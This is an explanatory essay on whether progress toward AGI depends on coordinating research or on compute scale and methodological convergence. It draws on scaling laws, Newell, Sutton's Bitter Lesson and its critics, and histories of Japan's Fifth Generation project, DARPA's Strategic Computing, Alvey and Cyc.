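# Does progress toward artificial general intelligence depend on how research is coordinated, or on scale and convergence?

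## What are the competing claims, and what would count as evidence for each?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies are building increasingly capable general-purpose models, and several of them name AGI as their goal. No government, company or scientific body decides which of them works on what. Some people think this lack of coordination wastes work and delays AGI. Others think progress comes mostly from computing power and good ideas spread anyway, so a common plan would change little. A third group thinks the labs are already too similar and that the method they share is slowing them down.

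The definition of AGI above is one of many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and objects that the same system can pass under one definition and fail under another. OpenAI's 2018 definition, which Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) quote in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They also cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different test, which was whether systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues based their 2025 definition on psychometrics. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated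 adult. François Chollet, whom the same paper discusses, thinks benchmark scores cannot settle the matter, because enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions of AGI come from the companies whose models they would be used to judge. This became a practical concern on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Australian specialists largely disagreed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

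Whether anything has delayed AGI depends on what counts as AGI. Someone who accepts the economic test will see each model that does more office work as a step forward, while someone who wants a machine that learns from as little experience as a child does may see the same model as a detour. Most of the usable evidence is therefore about things researchers can measure now, such as benchmark scores and the amount of computing needed to reach them.

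### What goes into a frontier model, and who builds one

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Developers build such models by deep learning. They feed a very large number of examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The report, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, puts the computing cost of one frontier training run at about $500 million and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

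Companies spend such sums partly because of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Bengio and colleagues write that the relationship has held across a millionfold range of model sizes, but that it is an empirical regularity and may break down at untested scales. Lower error also does not guarantee a product people want. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved in line with the scaling laws.

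The other route to a better model is algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Researchers express it as a compute-efficiency gain, so a change that reaches the old score with a quarter of the operations is a fourfold gain. According to a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, "algorithmic" is a bit of a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from cleaner and better-chosen data. The essay also distinguishes improvements that cut compute by the same factor at every scale from scale-dependent innovations, which cut it by a larger factor in larger training runs. Scale-dependent innovations make it harder to separate the effect of ideas from the effect of compute, because a group with little compute hardly benefits from them.

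Bengio and colleagues list twelve language systems from around the end of 2025 as examples, each from a different developer. They include OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the Chinese models Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Companies developed eleven of the twelve, and Swiss public institutions developed the other, Apertus. Not all twelve were at the frontier. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he expects AI to end up like cloud computing, with three or perhaps four firms, because entering the market takes so much money and skill.

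Andy Konwinski (2026) describes a similar situation but is more worried about it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he writes that the best models, the largest computing clusters and many of the most talented researchers are inside a few closed private labs. He thinks this resulted from the incentives of a few organisations and individuals, not from anyone's design. Each lab plans its own research closely, but the labs lack coordination with each other, meaning deliberate agreement or direction about who works on what, with which resources, or how fast.

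### What "uncoordinated" and "converging" can mean

People who call AI research uncoordinated may have any of three conditions in mind, and the remedies differ.

One is duplication, in which several groups do the same work without knowing of or using one another's results. *MACC* (2026), a paper on how to organise scientific exploration by many AI agents, traces duplication to incentives. Institutions reward priority and novelty, so researchers keep their results to themselves, and others then test the same hypotheses again. The argument is about science in general, but commercial secrecy could produce the same effect. Handing the research to AI agents could make duplication worse, since agents that cannot see one another's intermediate results will repeat one another's computations. Repeating an experiment on purpose to check it is useful, however, and the same paper lists a lack of replication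 among the faults of present incentives.

A different complaint is fragmentation, in which groups work on separate problems or methods and do not combine their results. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), confusion over the word "intelligence" has fragmented AGI research in this way. Some people want a high-performance tool, while others want to understand and recreate the human mind, and the two groups pursue incompatible plans under the same name.

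Diversity of approaches is the range of distinct methods that people are pursuing at one time, and many would call it a virtue. It can be hard to distinguish from fragmentation, because both involve many groups using many methods. The difference is whether groups use each other's results. If a group working on robots finds a better way to train networks and the language-model groups adopt it, the field is diverse but not fragmented. The number of labs is a poor measure of diversity, since ten labs that all tune the same kind of model in secret will duplicate much of each other's work while using nearly the same approach.

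"Convergence" also has more than one meaning. It can mean that different groups come to use the same methods, which few dispute. Bengio and colleagues note that most leading general-purpose models use one network design, the transformer, which weighs how relevant each part of the input is to the others. It can also mean that different groups end up with models that behave alike. Groups can converge in one sense but not the other, as Amodei's interview shows. He doubts that rival AI systems would keep one another in check, and speaks of three or four companies building models "derived from the same thing". But when discussing profits, he insists that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things and differ even in the kinds of programming they do well. These remarks are consistent if the first concerns where the models come from and the second concerns what they do, but either one alone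 would be misleading.

### The three claims

The first claim is that scattered effort slows progress. One argument for it is duplication, since a lab that rediscovers a rival's result uses resources it could have put into something new. Another is that general intelligence has several ingredients, which somebody has to put together. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) offers a philosophical version of this second argument. It argues that the constraints on general intelligence sit at different levels of description and do not reduce to one another, so meeting one is not by itself progress on the rest. If that framework is right, the paper concludes, AGI requires coordinated progress on all of them, and no single new architecture or advance in computing will produce it.

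"Coordinated progress" here means progress on several fronts, which separate groups might achieve without a plan, provided they read and use one another's work. So the need for coordinated progress isn't quite an argument for coordinating the labs. The scatter claim also needs the premise that the groups don't read and use one another's work, or that they do it too slowly.

The scale claim is that growing compute and the spread of common methods make coordination largely irrelevant. Amodei argued for the part about compute in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he told Patel that he still believes it. In his view, clever new techniques do not matter very much, but a few other things do: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working as everything grows, and some technical measures that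 keep the computation numerically stable. He says that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, now shows the same steady gains from scale that text prediction did earlier.

Patel remarks that very few technologies seem to diffuse as fast as algorithmic progress in AI. Epoch AI says that if many groups can easily replicate an innovation, another lab will catch up soon after one makes a breakthrough. If ideas matter less than people think, and the ones that do matter reach everybody, then a planner has little to do.

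The claims about scale and convergence could each fail alone. Compute might explain most of what models can do while the remaining secrets stay secret, in which case a lab with both the compute and the secrets stays ahead. Supporters of the two claims also don't always notice that labs can pool compute. If scale matters most, coordinating ideas may be pointless, but putting everyone's chips into one training run could matter a good deal.

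The remaining claim, which might be called the monoculture claim, is that convergence on one method slows progress because too little else gets tried. Its best-known advocates are researchers who doubt that larger language models will ever be enough to reach AGI. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes two of them, Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until last year, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks the field is returning to an "age of research". The claim's weakness, according to the article, is that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and the doubt rests largely on a hunch about what intelligence must involve.

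Both camps agree that a language model needs trillions of words of training text and that a person needs far fewer. Patel, paraphrasing the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton, suggested to Amodei that a system with the true core of human learning would not need so much data, and that the labs may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei granted that the difference is a genuine puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter, and much of the disagreement is about whether that guess is right.

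Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related argument, that luck and incentives often decide which research goals win. They point out that the field neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which apply hand-written rules. They think shrinking diversity in research today may be a sign of a similar mistake, and they would spread computing resources more evenly across different goals and approaches. However, they want researchers to give up AGI as the field's guiding goal, so they are not arguing for ways to reach it sooner.

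The scatter claim and the monoculture claim both criticise the present arrangement, but they imply opposite remedies. If research is too scattered, the labs should merge programmes, divide up the problems and share what they find, whereas a monoculture calls for more groups going their own way, with money for ideas that most experts expect to fail. Both claims could still be partly true, with a lot of duplicated work on the popular method and too little support for anything else. Konwinski in effect proposes a remedy for that combination, a research commons that would pool computing power and talent across institutions, and whose smaller budget might push it toward architectures and other research paths that the big labs overlook. A coordinator can in principle require a variety of approaches, and history offers some evidence on whether coordinators actually do so.

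### What each claim would lead one to expect

Four observable matters bear on the choice between the claims.

| What to look at | If scattered effort slows progress | If scale and convergence make coordination largely irrelevant | If convergence on one method slows progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far training compute explains performance | Only in part: labs with equal compute differ widely, because each lacks results that others hold | For the most part | For the most part among models of the shared kind, with shrinking returns; other methods could do better with equal compute |
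| How fast rivals catch up | Slowly, and by redoing the work | Quickly, with no agreement between them | Quickly on the shared method, slowly when someone departs from it |
| Where large advances came from | Programmes that brought the results of several groups together | More compute for known methods, and ideas that several groups were close to anyway | Small or unfashionable groups outside the dominant method of the day |
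| What merging labs would do | Speed progress up, by ending duplication and pooling compute | Change little, apart from the effect of a larger pool of compute | Slow progress down, by removing independent bets |

None of these tests cleanly separates the claims. If researchers found that compute explains most of the difference between models, that would count against the scatter claim, but it would do little to separate the scale claim from the monoculture claim. When every lab trains the same kind of model, compute is one of the few things that still varies much, so it will explain most of the variation whether or not a better method exists. Separating those two claims would require testing different methods at equal compute, which is expensive, and people who already believe in the popular method have little reason to pay for it.

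A lab may catch up with the leader by reading a paper, by distillation (training its own model on the outputs of the leader's), or by redoing the research independently. All three can look equally quick on a chart of release dates, so they have to be counted separately. Only the third duplicates work, and if it is the most common, labs can catch up quickly while still wasting a great deal of effort.

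Evidence about where past advances came from is prone to survivorship bias. People remember the outsiders who were right and forget the far larger number who were wrong, so a list of breakthroughs from unfashionable groups is weak evidence unless we also know how many such groups there were and what they cost.

Merging is the hardest to observe because nobody has merged the leading labs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* treats the effect on speed as an open question even for a single American-led project. Pooled compute would push toward faster progress, but the paper leaves open whether other slowdowns would cancel that out and how much China would speed up in response. A merger could therefore slow the merged project while speeding up the world's progress toward AGI, or the reverse.

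## Did fragmentation hold back AI research before deep learning?

People have complained for at least fifty years that research on the mind is too scattered to fit together. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) wrote that each paper from a psychology symposium was excellent but that he could not put them together. Newell was both a psychologist and a founder of AI, and his colleagues later made similar complaints about AI itself. They thought that vision, language, planning and learning had become separate fields and that hardly anyone was still trying to build a whole mind. Then, within about ten years, deep learning took over most of those fields without anyone having planned it.

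### Newell's complaint and his remedy

Newell thought experimental psychologists spent most of their effort on two activities. They discovered phenomena, such as the way people miscount or forget under particular conditions, and ran many experiments on each one. They also framed theoretical questions as choices between two opposites, such as whether the mind processes items one at a time or all at once. In a few minutes he listed 59 phenomena, and he added 24 oppositions.

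The title refers to the parlour game in which a player identifies something by asking yes-or-no questions. Unlike the answers in the game, those in psychology never seemed to settle anything. Newell took an example from an issue of *Science* he had just received. People who hear a different series of items in each ear find it easier to repeat one whole series and then the other than to alternate between ears. The first explanation was eighteen years old, and hundreds of papers had followed. Two psychologists had now proposed another explanation, which Newell was confident would not settle the matter either.

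He blamed this partly on the variety of methods people can use for the same task. If a theory lists mental operations but leaves out the control structure, which determines when each operation runs, its supporters can explain nearly any result by supposing that the subjects went about the task differently. He also blamed psychologists' habit of carrying forward only a brief summary of each experiment, which meant a new finding could conflict with older ones without anyone noticing.

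Newell suggested three ways for psychologists to overcome fragmentation. They could write models complete enough to carry out the experimental task, where many papers offered only a flow chart. They could study all of a single complex task, such as chess, so that every experiment had to fit with the others. Or they could keep their many small tasks but build one program that took in the instructions for each task and performed it.

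The single program occupied much of Newell's later career, according to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015). He called it Soar, presented it as a unified theory of cognition, and worked on it until he died in 1992. *Anatomy of a Task* traces the idea of such a theory to a book Newell published in 1990, and defines it as one that describes a "single set of mechanisms for all of cognitive behavior". In Soar, every task is a search through possible steps. If-then rules propose the next step. When they don't settle on one, the program works on that impasse as a separate problem and stores the solution as a new rule.

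In the last pages of the 1973 paper, Newell exempts AI from his complaint, which complicates using the paper as evidence about AI. He felt that AI had "the ingredients of accumulation" because robots had improved and new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. His main example was Terry Winograd's 1972 language program, which used hand-written rules to converse about a simulated world of toy blocks. But this is shaky evidence that AI was in good health, because a field can accumulate results for years with methods it later abandons, as language research did when it moved to statistics.

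### Vision, language and planning become separate fields

AI's first conference, in 1956, had ten participants, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, and a field that small doesn't need a plan to stay together. Aaron Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, thought much of the later splitting came from growth. As problems turned out to contain deep sub-problems, researchers could barely keep up with their own area, and they set up separate conferences and journals. Many had trained in other disciplines and had to learn AI quickly, often by reading only what their supervisors read. Sloman also blamed fashion. When early predictions failed, people repeatedly decided they had been using the wrong tools, and each new set of tools produced another faction that ignored the rest.

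AI researchers were also divided by method. In *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Paul Cohen (1991) reviewed 150 of the conference's papers and found that the researchers followed two methodologies. Neither was enough on its own for both designing and analysing AI systems, but each had strengths the other lacked, and Cohen proposed combining them.

People had different ideas about what the field had lost. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nils Nilsson (1995) argued that it was the original goal. Early researchers had wanted programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, but over time the emphasis had shifted to "performance programs", which are highly competent in one limited area. Nilsson believed that the field was about to return to its original goal. He expected the new general programs to use the specialised ones as tools, as people do, so the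 narrow work would not be wasted.

Ronald Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, his presidential address to the main American AI association, the AAAI, thought fragmented research could fail even if every specialty succeeded. In his view, intelligence comes from many coupled components, none of which is intelligent in isolation. If vision researchers study only vision and planning researchers study only planning, nobody studies how the components interact. He wanted more work on architecture (the overall design that connects the parts), more large projects that build complete systems, and grand challenges to bring people together. Brachman had a stake in this, since he acknowledged that a centralised association is worth less to a fragmented field, and he concluded that the AAAI was more essential than ever.

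Sloman had a more practical worry. He doubted that anyone could combine the fragments into a human-like system, because their makers had not designed them to fit together. He proposed starting from detailed scenarios of what such a system should do and working backwards to a set of milestones. Researchers could agree that the milestones were worth reaching even if they disagreed about how to reach them.

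John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom continued Newell's programme most directly, and in 2017 they proposed a "standard model of the mind". They wanted researchers to write down what they already agreed on, as particle physicists had done, so that results from different groups would become comparable. They drew their draft from three existing designs, Soar, ACT-R and Sigma. It had a working memory, separate long-term stores for facts and for skills, modules for perception and movement, and a cycle that selects one action at a time, roughly every twentieth of a second in humans.

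Even sympathetic colleagues had doubts about a standard model of the mind. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) grants that AI researchers without a unifying framework can resemble the blind men describing an elephant, but warns that a premature model could marginalize promising approaches. It also argues that the comparison with physics fails, because there are no symmetry laws to make the model predictive and little agreement about which elements belong in it. Bello and Bringsjord questioned whether the evidence of convergence was good enough in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*. Their doubt was reasonable, because Rosenbloom worked on Soar with Laird before he developed Sigma, according to the podcast Brain Inspired, so two of the three designs that agreed had a builder in common.

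### The unification that nobody planned

By 2017 the separate fields had begun to converge by another route, starting with speech recognition. In 2012 research groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported that neural networks with many layers recognised speech better than the older statistical systems, in some tests by a wide margin.

The turning point in vision came the same year, at an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to sort pictures into a thousand categories, and an answer counted as wrong only if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The best entry in 2011 had an error rate of about 26%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Many vision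 researchers soon switched to neural networks.

The decisive step in language was the transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017 to improve machine translation. Other groups found that it worked for nearly everything else people do with text. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, also at Google, cut images into small patches and gave them to a transformer as though they were words. With enough training data, the transformer did at least as well as networks designed specifically for vision.

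None of this followed a plan to integrate AI's subfields. The Toronto group wanted to win an image contest, and the Google team wanted better translation. Six years before neural network research began to bring the fields together, Sloman had listed it, under its older name of connectionism, among the fashions that were breaking AI apart.

Researchers did coordinate to some extent, however, through shared tests. Everyone in the ImageNet contest used the same pictures and scoring, so other researchers could not dismiss a result from three people in Toronto as a matter of taste. The organisers set how methods would be compared but let entrants choose their own methods. This provided some of the comparability that Newell had found lacking in psychology, without any agreement on theory.

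It's also debatable how closely the result matches what the integrators wanted. A current language model that follows written instructions for thousands of tasks looks a lot like Newell's single program, and when it calls a calculator or a search engine it does roughly what Nilsson predicted. But Newell wanted an explanation of how people think, and a language model's success doesn't provide one. Researchers have only partly built Brachman's coupled components. Transformer points out that a language model that has memorised the books on driving still cannot drive a car, and the system that steers a Waymo taxi could not write an article. Both systems are neural networks, so the fields now share a method, but that doesn't mean anyone has combined their abilities in one machine.

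### Sutton's argument from cases

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) explained this history by the cost of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He argued that most researchers plan as though the computing available to them will stay the same, which leaves building in more human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. This works over the length of a typical project, but over a slightly longer period far more computing becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

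Sutton concedes that a program could in principle combine built-in knowledge with methods that use extra computing. In practice, he thinks, researchers who work on one have less time for the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computing harder to use.

He supports this with four cases. In chess, the methods that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to capture how people understand the game. They said brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played.

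Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, which became irrelevant once others applied search at scale. Learning mattered more than it had in chess. The programs learned to estimate how good a position was by playing against themselves, another way of using computation to improve play.

In the 1970s DARPA, the American military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states and estimate the probabilities from data. The statistical methods, which needed much more computation, won. Over the following decades statistical methods came to dominate language processing as well, and deep learning later relied even less on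 built-in knowledge and more on computation.

Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or hand-designed image features. Sutton writes that the field has discarded all these methods. Modern networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and a few assumptions about which changes to an image don't matter.

He infers a cycle from the cases. Researchers build knowledge into their programs, which helps at first and satisfies them, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses more computing for search or learning. He advises building in only general methods of discovery, because the world is too complex to write into a program by hand.

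If Sutton is right, the integrators' programme had a problem that better organisation would not have fixed. A 1985 project to join the best hand-built vision system to the best hand-built language system would probably have combined two systems that the field later abandoned. But his account also suggests a way that coordination could have helped, which he doesn't discuss. Researchers make the mistake because their projects are shorter than the time it takes for computing to grow, so a funder that planned over decades could in principle have corrected it.

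### What the critics reply

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, answered within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that human knowledge had only moved elsewhere. People designed convolution because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and a network that had to learn this from examples would need vastly more computing. People also choose the network's structure and how to train it, and they label the training pictures.

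He gave the example of a network for autonomous driving that misread a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People would not make that mistake because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red under changing light. The network had no such ability built in and had not learned it from tens of millions of training images.

His other objections concerned resources. Humans learn from a handful of examples, while a network may need millions. Only very large companies can pay for the biggest training runs. Chips were improving more slowly than before, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

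Brooks was right that this approach is expensive, given what a frontier training run now costs, but he also said it was not a sustainable way to make further progress. Companies have sustained it for the seven years since, by buying more chips as well as waiting for better ones. His point about convolution is weaker than it was in 2019, because transformers now do well on images with much less built-in knowledge of that kind. The claim that people still put a great deal of ingenuity into designing networks and training data seems right, but it doesn't really contradict Sutton, who objects to people writing in what they know about chess or vowels. A commenter on Brooks's post described the remaining problem well: the built-in knowledge has to rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and it is not at all obvious how to do that.

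KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) lists the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson and the data scientist Katherine Bailey among Sutton's notable critics. It also argues that many AI researchers want to learn about the nature of intelligence, and that a higher score may not tell them much about it. Newell had the same aim. Sutton's cases show which programs won, but they can't show whether the losing research taught anyone something about the mind.

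### Were the cases chosen after the fact?

Sutton picked four fields in which the winning method was already known. That makes a pattern easy to find, and it leaves out general methods that used plenty of computing and still lost. Evolutionary computation, which develops programs by random variation and selection, is on Sloman's list of fashions. It can use as much computing as is available, but it did not become the dominant method in chess, Go, speech or vision. So researchers may learn from Sutton's lesson to prefer methods that scale, but not which of those methods will work.

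The essay's cases are also less clear-cut than it suggests. In the National Research Council's *Achieving Intelligence* (2004), Daphne Koller and Alan Biermann examined the history of chess and checkers programs and found that success depended on better representations and algorithms as well as raw computing power.

Speech recognition is a similar case. In *The Importance of Importance* (1999), David Waltz said that practical speech recognisers contained few ideas that people hadn't had in the 1970s, and that the earlier ideas had been adequate but the computers had not. He made an exception for hidden Markov models, which he called important and new since the seventies, though Sutton says they were already competing in that decade. Whichever date is right, speech recognition needed a new idea as well as faster machines.

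Waltz's remarks do support Sutton's argument in another way, since he gave the address in 1998, before deep learning and before programs had mastered Go. Someone who applied his view of speech to other fields would have been right about vision, Go and later language models, and most of the rise of language models came after Sutton's own essay. Because people had noticed the pattern before these later cases, it is harder to dismiss as hindsight.

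The encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, which concluded that the field had adhered strongly to Sutton's principles. These papers are a fairer sample than the four famous success stories. Still, they show what vision researchers did, and the researchers could have been following a fashion.

### How neural networks survived

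Sutton's argument leaves out how neural networks survived long enough to succeed. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, but by 1971, according to Transformer, hand-written rules had largely displaced the approach. This was partly deliberate. In *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI* (2005), Alan Mackworth, then the AAAI's president, recalled that the young field had established itself by "vigorously attacking and excluding" rivals, including neural networks and even probability theory.

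Neural networks survived because the people who rejected them did not control every department and budget. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Hinton and Ronald Williams, published an influential account of how to train networks with several layers. In 1987 researchers in the area started their own conference, now called NeurIPS. At Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone company, Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks for reading handwriting. In 2004, when neural networks were out of favour again, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme under Hinton.

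This is good evidence for diversity of approaches. If a single committee had allocated all AI funding in 1975 and shared the attitudes Mackworth describes, it might well have ended the work. The separate conferences and journals that Sloman complained about also helped by giving an unpopular group somewhere to publish. But a committee could have deliberately kept a few unpopular projects alive at little cost. Survivorship bias also weakens the evidence, since other minority groups lasted just as long without producing anything comparable.

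It is harder to say how long this disfavour delayed progress. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained their network on two graphics cards made for video games and about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and neither the cards nor the photographs existed in the 1980s. If Waltz's point about speech also applies to vision, early neural-network researchers had roughly the right idea but far too little computing power, and more money or better coordination would not have brought the 2012 result forward by decades. More groups working on neural networks in the 1990s might have found the necessary training techniques sooner, but they would still have had to wait for the hardware and the data.

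## Did centrally planned AI programmes do better than scattered research?

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build computers for artificial intelligence. The United States and Britain started large programmes in 1983, and in 1984 a consortium of American companies began a project to write down human common sense by hand. In each case a central office or a single leader decided which research to fund. All four fell short of their main aims, although each produced something useful.

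### Japan bets on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) conceived the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project because it wanted the country to pioneer new kinds of computer after decades of catching up with foreign ones. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) includes an extract from an overview by Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project, describing its origins. Between 1979 and 1981, a committee and its subcommittee held well over a hundred meetings to decide what to build. They chose machines that would reason from stored knowledge, with many processors working at once. Programmers would write facts and rules in a logic language, and the computer would work out what follows. The target was a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second.

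MITI paid for the Fifth Generation research, which cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million), according to Ishikawa (1993) in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Around 100 young engineers did the work at a new central institute, ICOT, with staff from the computer manufacturers. They were to develop basic technologies first, then subsystems, then the whole prototype. The plan had some flexibility, since ICOT planned each stage in detail only at the end of the one before, as *R&D History of the FGCS Project* explains. But the committee had settled on logic programming before the first stage began.

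The engineers soon found that Prolog, the logic language they had started with, could not express several processes running at once, which a parallel computer needs. Ueda, one of the engineers, designed a replacement called GHC, and the project rebuilt its software around it. Furukawa considered this the most important achievement for the project's success. So the planners could correct a mistake within logic programming, but they never seriously tested whether logic programming was the right choice.

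The finished system reached about 150 million inferences per second, within the planned range, according to an evaluation by Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and others. Yet its applications never got beyond demonstrations, and the manufacturers became disenchanted. Faster logical inference turned out not to be what customers needed. Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, concluded that a whole computing system could be built on logic programming and do useful work, but that it was not so much easier to use that people would switch immediately. He also concluded that special hardware did not run knowledge-based programs better than ordinary hardware.

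Most of these judgements came from people who wanted the project to do well, so their criticisms are more credible than their praise. Shapiro (1992) joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had used the evaluation workshop to press MITI's officials to extend ICOT's life. He had ties to the project himself, since his own language was one of those that led to GHC. Most of the reviewers thought the hardware would matter less in the long run, and they seemed to agree that the software had less impact because it ran only on the project's own machines.

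In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) guessed that the project's economic impact had so far been close to zero, but he thought economic impact was the wrong test for basic research. Stevens believed many people were confused about whether the project was basic research or product development. That confusion made it possible to call the same results a success or a failure.

### Strategic Computing and the parts that did not connect

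The American programme, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, was more ambitious. It cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned this history but later withdrew its support, so Roland and Shiman were free to reach their own conclusions, though they never got full access to the agency's records.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, imagined the programme as a pyramid. Shared facilities were at the bottom, then microchips, then new computer designs, then AI software, with machine intelligence at the top. Universities and companies would develop the layers, and DARPA's managers would make sure they fitted together.

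Robert Cooper, the agency's director, had to get the money from Congress, and he wanted to promise specific products: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and battle-planning software for the navy. Kahn thought research was too uncertain for such promises. According to Good Science Project's *The autonomous land vehicle, pilot's associate and battle management*, Cooper also knew how uncertain it was, but he thought DARPA had to make them to get a bigger computing budget. The published plan contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable, and nobody ever reconciled them.

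Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. One manager wanted a single contractor to combine everyone's AI software, but he left before fully developing the idea. His colleague Saul Amarel reorganised the offices and then spent much of his time fighting budget cuts. Jack Schwartz, who came next, did not believe anyone could coordinate a technology this complex, and he funded whatever was going well.

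The results were uneven. DARPA had hoped for a general-purpose expert system adaptable to many tasks, but researchers couldn't combine the necessary abilities in one program. The self-driving vehicle failed because computer vision wasn't good enough to follow the road, and DARPA cancelled it along with the pilot's assistant. The navy got two useful expert systems, and a program for planning military transport worked so well in the 1991 Gulf War that some people said it had repaid all the AI spending. By then DARPA was giving up on machine intelligence and turning to fast computers for scientific problems.

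Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed "for want of connection". Its managers were trying to fit together components that nobody had invented yet, and when one was late, everything that depended on it was late too. But Roland and Shiman also describe the management as erratic and staff turnover as disruptive. This makes the programme a poor test of central planning, because no plan lasted long enough for anyone to see whether it would have worked.

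Some of the best results came from looser kinds of coordination. Charles Wayne, who managed speech research from 1988, created a standard collection of recorded speech, and research groups tested their systems at annual meetings on samples that DARPA supplied. By the autumn of 1989, the Sphinx system could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to normal speed. The ImageNet contest later did much the same for vision. DARPA also ran MOSIS, a service that manufactured chips designed by university researchers, who could not have afforded a factory. DARPA could run both the speech tests and the chip service without knowing in advance which approach would win.

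### Britain and Cyc

The Japanese project alarmed other countries. Stevens lists Britain's Alvey Programme and the American consortium MCC, which started Cyc, among the responses. A British minister told the House of Lords that the computer industry had asked for the Alvey Committee because of growing concern about overseas competition (Hansard, 1983).

Alvey was a five-year, £350 million programme, according to *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987). Two government departments and a research council funded companies and universities to do early-stage research together, before the companies began competing over products. Hansard (1988) lists knowledge-based systems, software engineering and chip technology among its main areas.

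Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey until 1987, accepts in *Look Back in Alvey* that its impact was apparently "less than optimal", though he credits it with improving collaboration between industry and universities and training skilled people. He argues that paying for research is not enough to create a high-technology industry. As the former director, he had some reason to look for causes outside the programme, but if he was right, better coordination of the research would not have fixed the main problem.

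Cyc had a much narrower plan and much steadier leadership. Douglas Lenat had built programs that made promising discoveries and then stopped making progress, and he thought they lacked common sense. In 1984 he set out to have people write down what everyone knows, in a formal language, until the program had enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Lenat and Guha (1990), in *CYC*, argued that the project might finish within another five years. It was still going in 1995, after a person-century of work, when Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements about them.

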